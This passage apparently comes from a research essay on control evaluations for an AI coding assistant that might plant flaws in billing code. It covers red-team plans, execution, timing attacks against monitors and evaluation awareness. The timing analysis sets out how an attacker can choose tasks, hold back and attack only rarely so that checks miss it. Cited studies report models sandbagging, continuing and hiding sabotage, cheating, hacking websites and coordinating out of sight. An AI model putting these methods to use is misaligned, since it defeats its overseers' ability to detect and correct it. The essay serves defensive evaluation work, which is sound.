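Redwood Research raises a more basic objection to relying on human strategies, which is that a model's best strategies may be hard for people to guess. Its main example is RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks that both AI agents and human experts have attempted. The agents ran the function that scores their work about eight times as often as the people did, and they explored huge branching trees of reasoning. A model made to imitate a person on such tasks might do much worse than one working in its own way.

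Evaluators could use reinforcement learning to let the model discover its best approach, but Redwood points out that the space of strategies may be too large to search. For instance, there are many ways to hide a message in ordinary text. A model may be much better at some than others, and people may not know which.

These examples differ in how much trouble they cause. People can easily understand the idea of checking one's score eight times as often, and they work differently mainly because their time is expensive. A red team that studies how the assistant works can write plans that take advantage of its speed. With hidden messages, the red team may know every method and still not know which one the assistant is good at. It would have to test them all, and the assistant could deliberately underperform on the one it is good at.

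The best available evidence on whether models can out-plan experts comes from safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of AI agents to reduce unwanted behaviour, such as deception or flattery, in smaller models. Each team had five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents surveyed earlier research, proposed ways to train the smaller model, tried each for about 30 minutes and checked its score. The score measured what proportion of the gap between the model's original behaviour and a perfect result the method closed, combined across several tests. The agents shared their results and could continue for up to 48 hours.

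For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten kinds of behaviour, and the study team implemented and scored them in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a similar result from another study, in which agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

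Anthropic cautions in its summary of the August study that this is not really a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether one compares averages or best results. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the ideas of six researchers closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human idea.

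The agents' winning ideas were mostly ones that people would guess, so this result does not confirm Redwood's objection. On flattery, 98% of the methods they proposed used a single published technique, which trains a model on its own non-flattering answers. On power-seeking, 95% belonged to one well-known family of training methods. The variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly while their scores rose. They seem to have won by refining familiar ideas many times with feedback, which the human researchers had no chance to do. The agents' lower cost also helped, since an hour of a researcher's time cost as much as about 37 hours of one agent's.

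Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested something close to a supplied strategy. They started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, which suggests that agents with time to experiment gain little from a human plan. However, the agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try, so the test doesn't show how well they would have done if they had been required to follow it.

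The agents' usual approach also seems to have missed some good ideas. In two additional runs, an AI judge let through only methods it considered new enough. The winning methods were more novel than the human ideas and scored as well as or better than the methods from ordinary runs. In separate simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on flattery. So unfamiliar plans can be better than familiar ones, but a model may need to be made to look for them.

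How much of this applies to attacks depends on who can experiment. The agents could try a method, see the score and try again. The deployed coding assistant usually can't, because a failed attempt may lead to its withdrawal, but the red team can run plans against a copy of the checks as often as it likes. The study is therefore a reason to avoid the weakest form of human-written strategy, a plan that someone writes after a day's thought and never revises. If the red team could experiment as much as the agents did, it might do as well as them, although the study doesn't test this.

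Familiar methods also don't cover every attack that is possible when many models act at once. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describe how OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unsanctioned shared message board in July 2026. A red team that thinks of the attacker as one assistant working alone is unlikely to write a plan that depends on cooperation, however often it refines its other plans.

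Evaluators can depend less on human imagination by collecting plans from several sources, including their own staff, a model they trust and the untrusted model itself. If they test all the plans and use the most harmful one, extra suggestions can't lower the result unless they take testing time away from better plans. The untrusted model may suggest a good plan that the red team missed. If all its plans are bad, the evaluators lose only the time spent testing them, but they can't conclude that the model has no better ones.

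## Execution: what the model must still do itself

With the red team's plan in its instructions, the coding assistant still has to write the flawed billing code. It has to find the right function, get the arithmetic wrong in the intended way and leave everything else working. The plan doesn't give it the skill to do this. In the AgentCyberRange tests, the best system failed two-thirds of the web tasks even after evaluators told it which pages were vulnerable and how.

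Researchers can measure execution separately by giving the model everything else it needs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) does this with a deliberately simple task. In each turn, the model receives one or more keys, looks up their values, and adds them to a running total. The keys serve as the plan, so the model has nothing to decide, and any wrong total is a failure of execution. Evaluators can make the task longer by adding turns or putting more keys in each turn.

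*LEAD* (2026) explains why this is worth measuring. Models' accuracy drops quickly as the number of steps grows, even when each step is easy, and recent work often traces these failures to execution rather than planning. When models write software or use tools, the plan is often trivial or already provided, but small errors in carrying it out add up.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) attributes more of the failure to poor planning. It argues that a model reasoning one step at a time picks steps that look good locally, goes wrong early and rarely recovers. When the model looks ahead and evaluates whole sequences of steps, it stays on a correct path for longer and recovers more often.

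These accounts may partly describe the same errors under different names. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes action-level errors, in which an agent has an appropriate plan but chooses or carries out the wrong action. Whether a bad step counts as one of these depends on how much the plan specified. If the red team only tells the assistant to put a rounding error in the billing code, the assistant still has to make many small decisions that a more detailed plan would have settled, so the red team has supplied less of the attack than it may think.

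Robotics offers an analogy. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a robot directly. Asked to open a drawer and put a bowl inside, the model understood the task but didn't account enough for how each action limited the next. On longer tasks, correcting its mistakes also used up steps it needed for the rest of the task.

### What subtle execution demands

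To keep a planted flaw unnoticed, an assistant has to do the ordinary task well. If the billing code fails its tests, an engineer will read it closely. Suppose the assistant does acceptable work on 80% of such tasks, and the flaw passes the checks 30% of the time when the surrounding code is sound and never otherwise. The attack then succeeds 24% of the time. The true rate could be lower, because writing code that does the task and hides a flaw may be harder than writing code that only does the task.

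The assistant also has to avoid mistakes over many steps. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and the assistant has an independent 2% chance of making a mistake on each. If it can work openly and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, it completes the plan about 90% of the time. If any mistake exposes it immediately, it succeeds about 36% of the time. A high score on an ordinary test that allows retries may therefore be weak evidence that the assistant can do subtle work.

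In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It believes the model may be able to perform every task in the report's sabotage scenarios, given enough computing time, no monitoring, and the freedom to retry after failing. When Anthropic argues from the model's limitations, it therefore relies mostly on what the model can't do reliably or covertly.

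One mistake a model can make is to reveal its plan. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it. In a simpler test of discretion, Anthropic gave models a password to keep secret and had another AI agent try to extract it over long conversations. None of the recent models reliably kept it secret.

Some plans also require consistent behaviour across separate conversations. Suppose a plan spreads one flaw over three tasks, and the coding assistant starts each task with no memory of the others. The pieces fit together only if the assistant divides the flaw the same way each time. If there were four equally natural ways to divide it and the assistant chose independently each time, all three choices would match only one time in 16. Copies of the same model have similar tendencies, so they may match more often, but evaluators would have to run the tasks separately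 to find out. If the red team puts the full plan in every prompt, it makes the choice for the assistant, and the test may overstate how well the assistant could coordinate with itself.

Redwood Research warns that a model able to follow such a plan might choose not to. This choice would be hard to detect because an honest model might also fail, and one wrong step out of 50 could be enough to cause failure. Redwood expects this kind of evasion to be easiest when the model already knows which actions would score well. An unwilling model learns this from a supplied plan, so it knows which actions to avoid.

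### Cyber agents with and without an expert's subtasks

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun et al., 2026) examines where AI agents get stuck when they attack a simulated company network. The agents had to move from one machine to others, reach a protected resource and clean up afterwards. They started with limited access to an ordinary computer in the workstation scenario and with administrator rights on a server in the server scenario.

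Lohrasbi and colleagues varied how much of the planning the model did itself. In one mode, a security expert who had solved both scenarios by hand supplied an ordered list of subtasks, nine for the workstation scenario and ten for the server scenario, and a way to check each one. In another, the model wrote its own subtasks from the overall goal. In the fully autonomous mode, it had only the goal and what it could see from the first machine, so it had to explore the network and decide what to do next.

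Five language models then acted as judges, each reading the full record of a run and choosing the main thing that had held the agent back. "Planning" meant the strategy was incomplete, badly ordered or based on untested assumptions. "Execution" meant the agent carried out a workable strategy incorrectly, and "recovery" meant it didn't change course despite useful evidence of failure. The table shows the leading diagnoses for four of the models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

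| Who plans | Workstation scenario | Server scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Expert supplies subtasks | Execution for three models; execution and planning tied for one | Planning for two; recovery for one; planning and recovery tied for one |
| Model writes subtasks | Planning for all four | Execution for three; execution and planning tied for one |
| Full autonomy | Planning for two; recovery for one; planning and surrounding software tied for one | Planning for three; no complete result for one |

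The workstation results fit the idea that supplying a plan leaves execution as the main difficulty. With the expert's subtasks, judges mentioned mistakes in writing commands in 18 of 30 judgements across all six models. When the models wrote their own subtasks, judges mentioned unsupported assumptions in 25 of 30. The judges didn't always agree. With expert subtasks, all five chose execution for GPT-5.1, but only two did for Gemini.

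The server results don't fit this idea. Planning and recovery were the leading problems even though the expert had supplied the subtasks, and no agent reached the last three of them. The judges often attributed failures to agents assuming that passwords and permissions would work. In all 20 judgements of the four models, the judges found that the agent never meaningfully adapted after a failure, compared with five of 20 in the workstation scenario. An agent can use a list of subtasks to see what to do next, but the list may not help when a step fails. A red team that wants to supply the whole strategy would also have to include instructions for handling such failures.

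The study has several limits as evidence about execution. Lohrasbi and colleagues analysed only the run that made the most progress for each combination of model, scenario and mode, so the results don't show how often a model can repeat that progress. No human experts checked the judges' diagnoses. At least four of the five judges agreed in 12 of the 23 complete sets of judgements for the four models, so about half the diagnoses would stay the same if any one judge were removed.

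The diagnoses also don't establish causes, because Lohrasbi and colleagues didn't correct a suspected problem and rerun the agent to see whether it got further. The surrounding software may also have caused some of the trouble. It used a copy of the acting model to decide whether each step had worked, and this copy sometimes accepted the creation of a file as evidence that a command had succeeded. In every setting, at least 72% of judgements attributed the agent's difficulties at least partly to this software or its checking step. A red team may therefore conclude that a model can't execute a plan when the problem is the red team's own tools.

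The simulated network also had no active defender, so agents could fail conspicuously and try again without being stopped. The study therefore measures whether agents could make progress with an attack, not how subtly they could do so.

### Attacks written out by hand

A flaw that a programmer writes by hand can bias the result in either direction, depending on how the programmer's skill compares with the assistant's.

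A careful programmer will probably write a stronger attack than the assistant would. The programmer can spend a day on ten lines of code, run them against a copy of the checks and throw away the versions that get caught, while the assistant may have only one attempt. If success depends mainly on care, the hand-written flaw should be at least as hard to catch as the assistant's, so the estimate should be conservative.

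The bias reverses if the assistant is better at this than the programmer. Redwood Research describes a similar limit on training a model with human examples, which can bring out the model's ability only up to the standard of the examples, or up to its ability to imitate them if that is lower. A model that plays chess at grandmaster level after such training may already have been capable of better play. Likewise, a hand-written attack tests the checks only against flaws the programmer is skilled enough to write.

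People and models may also succeed by different methods. Redwood gives the example of a model that fails to hack a system after training on human examples but could have succeeded by breaking the task down differently. A programmer writing the attack by hand would miss such a method even if they were as skilled overall as the assistant.

Hand-written code can also differ in style from the assistant's usual work. Redwood notes that a model might easily recognise whether it produced a given output, and the weaker model that scores the code may detect similar differences in style. It would then catch the programmer's flaws for a reason that wouldn't apply to the assistant's own, making the checks look more effective than they are. Evaluators can test for this by having the programmer write some harmless changes too. If these receive higher suspicion scores than the assistant's harmless changes,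 style is probably affecting the result.

Writing attacks by hand is also slow, so the sample is usually small. If a programmer writes 20 flaws and the checks miss two, the measured miss rate is 10%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. The company can allow for this uncertainty by using the upper end, but that doesn't correct for a programmer who is less skilled than the assistant.

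Evaluators can also write only the beginning of an attack and let the model continue. The think tank IST describes such tests by the UK AI Security Institute in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The model received a record of earlier reasoning and actions already moving towards sabotage. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors and often tried to disguise it. These results mainly concern the model's willingness to continue. To measure skill, an evaluator would also have to check whether the continuation worked and got past the safeguards.

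### Another model as the executor

Evaluators can instead give the plan to a different model they trust to try its best. This will usually understate the risk, because developers tend to trust weaker models more. Lohrasbi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. It failed the first of the expert's subtasks in the server scenario, while the best agent got as far as the seventh. A company using GPT-4o-mini as a stand-in might conclude that the plan was hopeless.

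A stronger model that really tries could overstate the risk, which is safer than understating it. But evaluators who doubt that the untrusted model is trying may also doubt that a stronger one is.

A generally stronger model can also be worse at the step that matters. With the expert's subtasks in the server scenario, the judges most often attributed Opus 4.5's failures to planning and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's to poor recovery. Differences like these make it risky to choose a stand-in by its overall score. The stand-in's coding style may also identify it, as a programmer's might.

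A retrained copy of the untrusted model is a closer match. Evaluators can train the copy to refuse fewer harmful requests, so harm aversion is less likely to hold it back. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task alongside its ordinary work. The retrained copy did slightly worse than the original.

This suggests that ordinary refusals weren't hiding much skill in the original model. But retraining can also damage skills, and a model that underperforms for some other reason might keep doing so after it learns to comply. Evaluators can test both versions and use the higher score, since the lower one adds no risk they need to account for.

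### Extra planning aids

Evaluators can keep the untrusted model as the executor and give it more help. They might divide the plan into smaller steps, let the model keep notes between conversations, or add software that compares several sequences of actions before choosing one.

Such help can improve execution even when the strategy stays the same. *LEAD* found that separating a long task into isolated steps improved reliability more than limiting how much text the model had to handle. If the deployed assistant won't have the same help, the test will tend to overstate the risk. The overstatement could be large if the assistant depends on passing notes between conversations and couldn't do so in deployment.

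Planning aids can also weaken an attack. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that a plan made at the start works well only if the environment is predictable enough for the plan to remain valid. In less predictable settings, researchers have moved towards methods that alternate planning with action. A fixed list of steps may keep the assistant on a path it would otherwise abandon. In the workstation scenario, for example, Opus 4.5 wrote its own subtasks, switched approaches when one wasn't working, and completed the objective.

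Telling a model to attack can lower its score. SHADE-Arena puts the secret task in the prompt, which Anthropic thinks may make the model more likely to mention it. A model with its own hidden goal wouldn't have those instructions in its prompt and might find the goal easier to conceal, so the test could understate how subtle such a model would be.

Evaluators can partly address these opposing effects by testing the model with and without each aid and keeping the highest result. But an unwilling model can still perform badly in every test, so planning aids reduce only the part of the execution shortfall caused by a lack of help.

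### What developers say about covert sabotage

Developers sometimes argue that a model couldn't carry out serious sabotage without being caught, whatever it planned. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) judged Claude Opus 4 to have weak deception abilities on complex tasks, but acknowledged that Anthropic lacked high confidence in its elicitation of those abilities.

Anthropic's reports in 2026 are more specific about the abilities and the elicitation. In February, Anthropic called the overall sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". However, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that one test of the model's ability to sabotage was "under-elicited", so much that it undermined confidence in the result. He recommends assuming that future models have the ability, since a model with hostile aims has an incentive to fail the test.

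Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was modestly better at acting covertly than earlier models. In SHADE-Arena runs with long written reasoning, it completed the secret task without detection about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for those models. Anthropic considered this rate low in absolute terms and concluded that the model couldn't perform complex covert tasks reliably. The company called its evidence moderately strong and noted that none of its capability tests directly measured the specific kinds of sabotage it was worried about.

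Anthropic looked for better prompts on SHADE-Arena but found none that significantly raised the success rate. It also tested the retrained copy that refused less. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for the task, so it couldn't rule out sandbagging, particularly because the model could probably tell it was being tested. Anthropic thought the obvious form of training, having the model practise against a monitor that reads its reasoning, would make the model perform unrealistically well. It suggested training a hidden goal into the model instead, which would also remove the need to put the secret in the prompt.

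There is some evidence against widespread sandbagging. Mythos Preview did somewhat better than earlier models on the secret-task tests, a plausible trend that Anthropic doubted it could have matched deliberately. But it did worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret. In one transcript from a separate test, it also deliberately submitted a worse-scoring answer to look less suspicious. Anthropic still thought sandbagging was unlikely, but was less confident than it had been for previous models.

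According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which it defines as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. This claim is central to the report, and many of its other arguments then use the lack of detected sabotage as evidence that little is taking place. OpenAI's caution about GPT-6 Astra, that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability, also applies to this inference.

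Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's claim is probably true for now, but is sceptical of the evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he points out that it comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert abilities might recognise. He adds that Anthropic worries it may be wrong about these abilities, and accepts that many of its other claims would then fail. He also questions whether Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. Models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and hacked real websites in three incidents, before a review uncovered the problem.

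In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

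## Timing: choosing when to act

Once the coding assistant has a plan and can write a working flaw, it still has to decide which of its several hundred tasks to use. This choice can matter more than the quality of the code. In the earlier example with tangled code, waiting for the right task made a single attempt five times as likely to succeed, with the same plan and skill.

Evaluators can assume good timing more easily than a good plan, because somebody has to write the plan first. To assume good timing, they only have to measure how often the attack works on each kind of task and then suppose that the assistant chooses the kind where it works most often.

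### The abilities behind good timing

A model needs several abilities to time an attack well, and it may have some without the others.

The assistant has to notice when one task offers a better chance to attack than another. It can see tangled code in the task itself, but it probably can't tell that the engineer has a backlog and is skimming, so it could miss some of its best chances.

An assistant also has to judge its own chance of success, because even the task it correctly ranks best may not be good enough. It might rightly see that tangled code is the best place for a flaw, but believe the flaw will get through nine times in ten when the true figure is three in ten. It would then attack when it might have done better to wait. An assistant that underestimated its chances might never attack.

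Telling a test from real use matters because a flaw planted in a test harms nobody and may give the assistant away.

An assistant that can do none of this could still attack so rarely that a small sample of its work would probably contain no attack. It would have to keep to roughly the same low rate across conversations that share no memory. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that frontier models could keep to a low rate researchers gave them, but when the models had to derive the rate themselves, none kept to it without extra help. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also covers selective attacks and very rare actions separately.

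### Assuming perfect timing

Suppose the assistant will see 100 tasks in which it could plant a flaw, and can make only one attempt. On 90 of the tasks the attempt has a 2% chance of success, and on the other 10 it has a 30% chance. If the assistant picks a task at random, its overall chance is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

If it always picks one of the 10 good tasks, its chance is 30%. A real assistant would probably fall in between. It might mark 8 of the 10 good tasks and 9 of the 90 poor ones as promising, then pick one of those 17 at random. Its chance would be (8 × 30% + 9 × 2%) / 17, or about 15%.

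The 30% is an upper limit however the assistant chooses. Let qᵢ be the chance of success on task i and wᵢ the probability that the assistant picks that task. The overall chance of success is then a weighted average, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it:

Σ wᵢqᵢ ≤ max qᵢ.

Evaluators who use the right-hand side don't need to know whether the assistant can spot tangled code, judge its own skill or recognise a test, because the assumption covers all of these abilities.

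It is conservative only for a given plan and skill level, because both affect every qᵢ. If the plan was weak or the assistant held back in the test, the 30% would still be too low.

When the stakes vary between tasks, evaluators should choose the best task to attack by expected harm, which is the chance of success multiplied by the harm. If one of the 90 poor tasks handles payroll for the whole company and a flaw there would do 50 times the usual harm, a 2% chance of success on that task is worse than a 30% chance on a task with the usual stakes.

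The average number of undetected flaws also depends on how many attempts the assistant gets. Suppose the company withdraws the assistant as soon as it catches a flaw, but the assistant can try again after any flaw that goes undetected. An assistant working through the 10 good tasks would then plant about 0.43 undetected flaws on average (0.3 + 0.3² + 0.3³ and so on), compared with 0.3 from a single attempt.

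With small samples, the estimate can be too high by chance. Suppose the attack's true success rate is 30% on each of the 10 good tasks. If evaluators try it 10 times on each task, there is about an 80% chance that at least one task will show a success rate of 50% or more. Overestimating the attack's success is safer than underestimating it, but it could make adequate checks look inadequate. Evaluators can avoid this by using one set of attempts to find the best tasks and a fresh set to measure the success rate on them.

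A company that can't accept a 30% risk might replace the assumption with a measurement. It could ask the assistant to mark the tasks where a flaw would be most likely to get through, then use the success rate on those tasks as its estimate. With the 17 marked tasks above, the estimate would fall from 30% to 15%.

However, the company would then depend on the assistant's effort again. An unwilling assistant could lower the estimate to 4.8% by marking tasks at random, or to 2% by marking only poor ones. The lower estimate is safe only if evaluators have elicited the assistant's best timing.

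The red team has little reason to choose the tasks itself unless running the attack on every task would cost too much, because its choice can't be better than the best task in the calculation.

### How many checks it takes to see a rare attack

Evaluators can also try to learn about timing by watching. They give the assistant ordinary tasks, inspect the work and count how often they find a planted flaw. Suppose the assistant plants a flaw with the same probability p on every task, and what it does on one task is independent of what it does on the others. The chance of seeing at least one flaw in m checks is then

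1 − (1 − p)^m,

because (1 − p)^m is the chance that all m tasks are clean. If the assistant attacks on one task in 1,000, a sample of 100 tasks has only a 9.5% chance of including an attack.

For a 95% chance of seeing one, evaluators need (1 − p)^m to equal 0.05, which takes about 3/p checks when p is small. That is about 3,000 checks for a rate of one in 1,000, and about 30,000 for a rate of one in 10,000. A 99% chance takes about 4.6/p checks.

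By the same arithmetic, evaluators who find no attacks in 3,000 checks can say with 95% confidence that the attack rate is below about one in 1,000. At that upper limit, an assistant that does 300 tasks a month would still attack nearly four times a year, and a company that gave the same model a million tasks could face up to 1,000 attacks.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every flaw they see. If they recognise only half, they need twice as many checks. This assumption is a serious limitation when the most important flaws are hard to spot.

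Checks are not independent when they have too much in common. Suppose evaluators reach 3,000 checks by running 30 different tasks 100 times each. If the assistant always attacks on one task in every 1,000 and never on the others, repeating a task adds no information. The chance of seeing an attack is about 3%, compared with 95% for 3,000 independent checks. A shared trigger has a similar effect. If the assistant attacks only in the last week of the financial year, no check run in June will reveal an attack.

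The rate can also differ from one check to the next. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* gives the more general formula, which multiplies the separate chances that each check is clean:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ).

If the assistant recognises every test and never attacks in one, each of these rates is zero, and running more tests won't reveal an attack.

Rare opportunities are also a problem for the assumption of perfect timing, because evaluators can only pick the best task from the ones they have. If one task in 1,000 offers an unusually good opportunity to attack, a test set of 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no such task, while the assistant might meet several in a year of work. Evaluators therefore need either a large set of tasks or people who deliberately look for the kinds of task where the checks are weakest.

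### When it pays to wait

Research on conflict between states offers a general theory of when an attacker should hold back. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models an actor with a secret way into a rival's computers, which it calls a *resource*. Using the resource may reveal it to the rival, who can then block it, but waiting is also risky because the rival may find it anyway.

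The *stakes*, s, are what the actor would gain by using the resource now. The actor knows the current stakes but only the probabilities of future ones. *Stealth*, S, is the probability that the resource will still work in the next period if the actor uses it now, and *persistence*, P, is that probability if the actor doesn't. The actor chooses a threshold T and uses the resource whenever the stakes are at least that high.

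Let G(T) be the average gain when the actor uses the resource, and let w be the weight that the actor gives to value one period later, such as 0.9. The total expected value of the resource, V, is

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV.

The first term covers periods when the actor uses the resource, gains something now and may be able to use it again. The second covers periods when the actor waits. Solving for V gives

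V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

The best threshold is the one that makes V largest. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die, so that the stakes in each period are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. With w at 0.9, the model gives these results:

| Persistence | Stealth | Best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | Use at any stakes | 3.66 |
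| 0.8 | 0.1 | Wait for 3 or more | 4.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | Wait for 3 or more | 5.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Use at any stakes | 12.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | Wait for 4 or more | 7.69 |

Persistence and stealth both make the resource more valuable, but they have opposite effects on timing. With persistence, an actor can wait for high stakes because the resource will last, whereas stealth lets the actor use it repeatedly, so there is little to lose by using it now.

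Waiting is also more valuable when a few occasions matter far more than the rest. With persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.4, making the six faces of the die worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 changes the best policy from acting on a roll of 3 or more to acting on a roll of 4 or more.

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four historical cases. One was Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. It relied on four unknown software weaknesses, any of which someone might have fixed, so its persistence was probably low. It was also stealthy enough to avoid detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high, so the model favours using it early, as the attackers apparently did.

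China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over a detained fishing captain, fits the model less well. China would probably have kept control of the market for years, but using that control was bound to alert other countries, which then invested in their own production. According to the model, China should have waited for a more important dispute.

The cases are weak evidence for the model because Axelrod and Iliev estimated persistence and stealth by judgement after the events. Still, the rare-earths case suggests that even a powerful state can time an attack badly. If AI models also make such mistakes, evaluations that assume perfect timing will overstate the risk, sometimes by a lot.

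For the coding assistant, persistence is roughly the chance that the company will still be using the same assistant and the same checks next month. Stealth is the chance that it will still be using both after an attack. Withdrawing the assistant as soon as the company catches one flaw is sensible, but it lowers stealth, which gives an attacker more reason to wait for an important task. If the company changes its checks often, persistence falls and an attacker has more reason to act early, on less important tasks.

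Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be saving its best resource. This is a problem for evaluators who watch an assistant do routine work. If most test tasks offer little to gain, a patient attacker would not attack during them, even if it didn't know they were tests.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

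*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that it is better understood as several partly related phenomena than as a single property. Measurements support this view, because the results depend a good deal on whether researchers ask the model, read its reasoning or watch what it does.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them directly which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and in each of the three closed model families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's) the newest model did best.

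Small differences between these scores may not mean much. A set of questions that worked well for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. Every model also tended to rate real conversations as more realistic when a Claude model had written the replies.

Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper bound on what models would notice unprompted, but this depends on models answering honestly. A model that pretended not to recognise tests would score too low, and the researchers didn't test for this. A single score can also understate how well a model could time an attack. An attacker doesn't need to classify every task correctly if it can act only where it is surest that the work is real.

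Researchers can instead count how often a model mentions being tested when nobody has asked. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on research by Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of a model from one experimental OpenAI training run. Apollo and OpenAI published this work in September 2025. Some training meant to improve the behaviour of another OpenAI model, o3, also at least doubled its rate.

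Newer models don't always say more often that they are being tested. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo found voiced awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may still recognise just as many tests. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of tests, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

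Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied a broader behavior, in which models reason about oversight or scoring outside the task. OpenAI warns on its page about the work that this reasoning may not stay readable in what a model writes as training continues.

Some researchers therefore look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced so much awareness of being tested. Neo Research found the ability to detect tests in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

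The important question for timing is whether a model acts differently once it recognises a test, and Anthropic's internal audits suggest that it often does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes system card figures showing that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. An AI judge assigned these scores after an investigator examined the model's internal activity. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the test results.

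*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added a line to a task saying it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the results as very tentative, and they come from a single setting that tempts models to cheat. Still, an abrupt change between neighbouring versions is a reason not to rely on measurements of an older model.

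*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models voiced evaluation awareness in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

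Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured helped or hurt greatly, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Infobae reports that, without such hints, models that correctly guessed the test was about heeding warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Infobae also notes that the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

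These results seem to conflict with the Fable 5.2 experiment, but the two studies measured different behaviour in different models. A model may also have inferred from the word "benchmark" what the evaluators wanted to see. The studies show that behaviour in a test can differ from behaviour in real use in either direction, so evaluators can't correct for test awareness by always adjusting the result the same way. Neither study shows a model saving an attack for real use.

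More realistic tests may help for a while, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) says that more capable models are better at spotting artificial settings, and that a test that looks realistic to one generation may not fool the next.

O'Brien considers evaluation awareness much less central to control evaluations than to tests of capability or propensity. This is right about timing if evaluators assume that the assistant times its attacks perfectly, because that assumption already implies that it never attacks during a test. But if the assistant writes the flaw itself, it could still recognise the test and write a less effective one.

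## Drawing out the model's best effort

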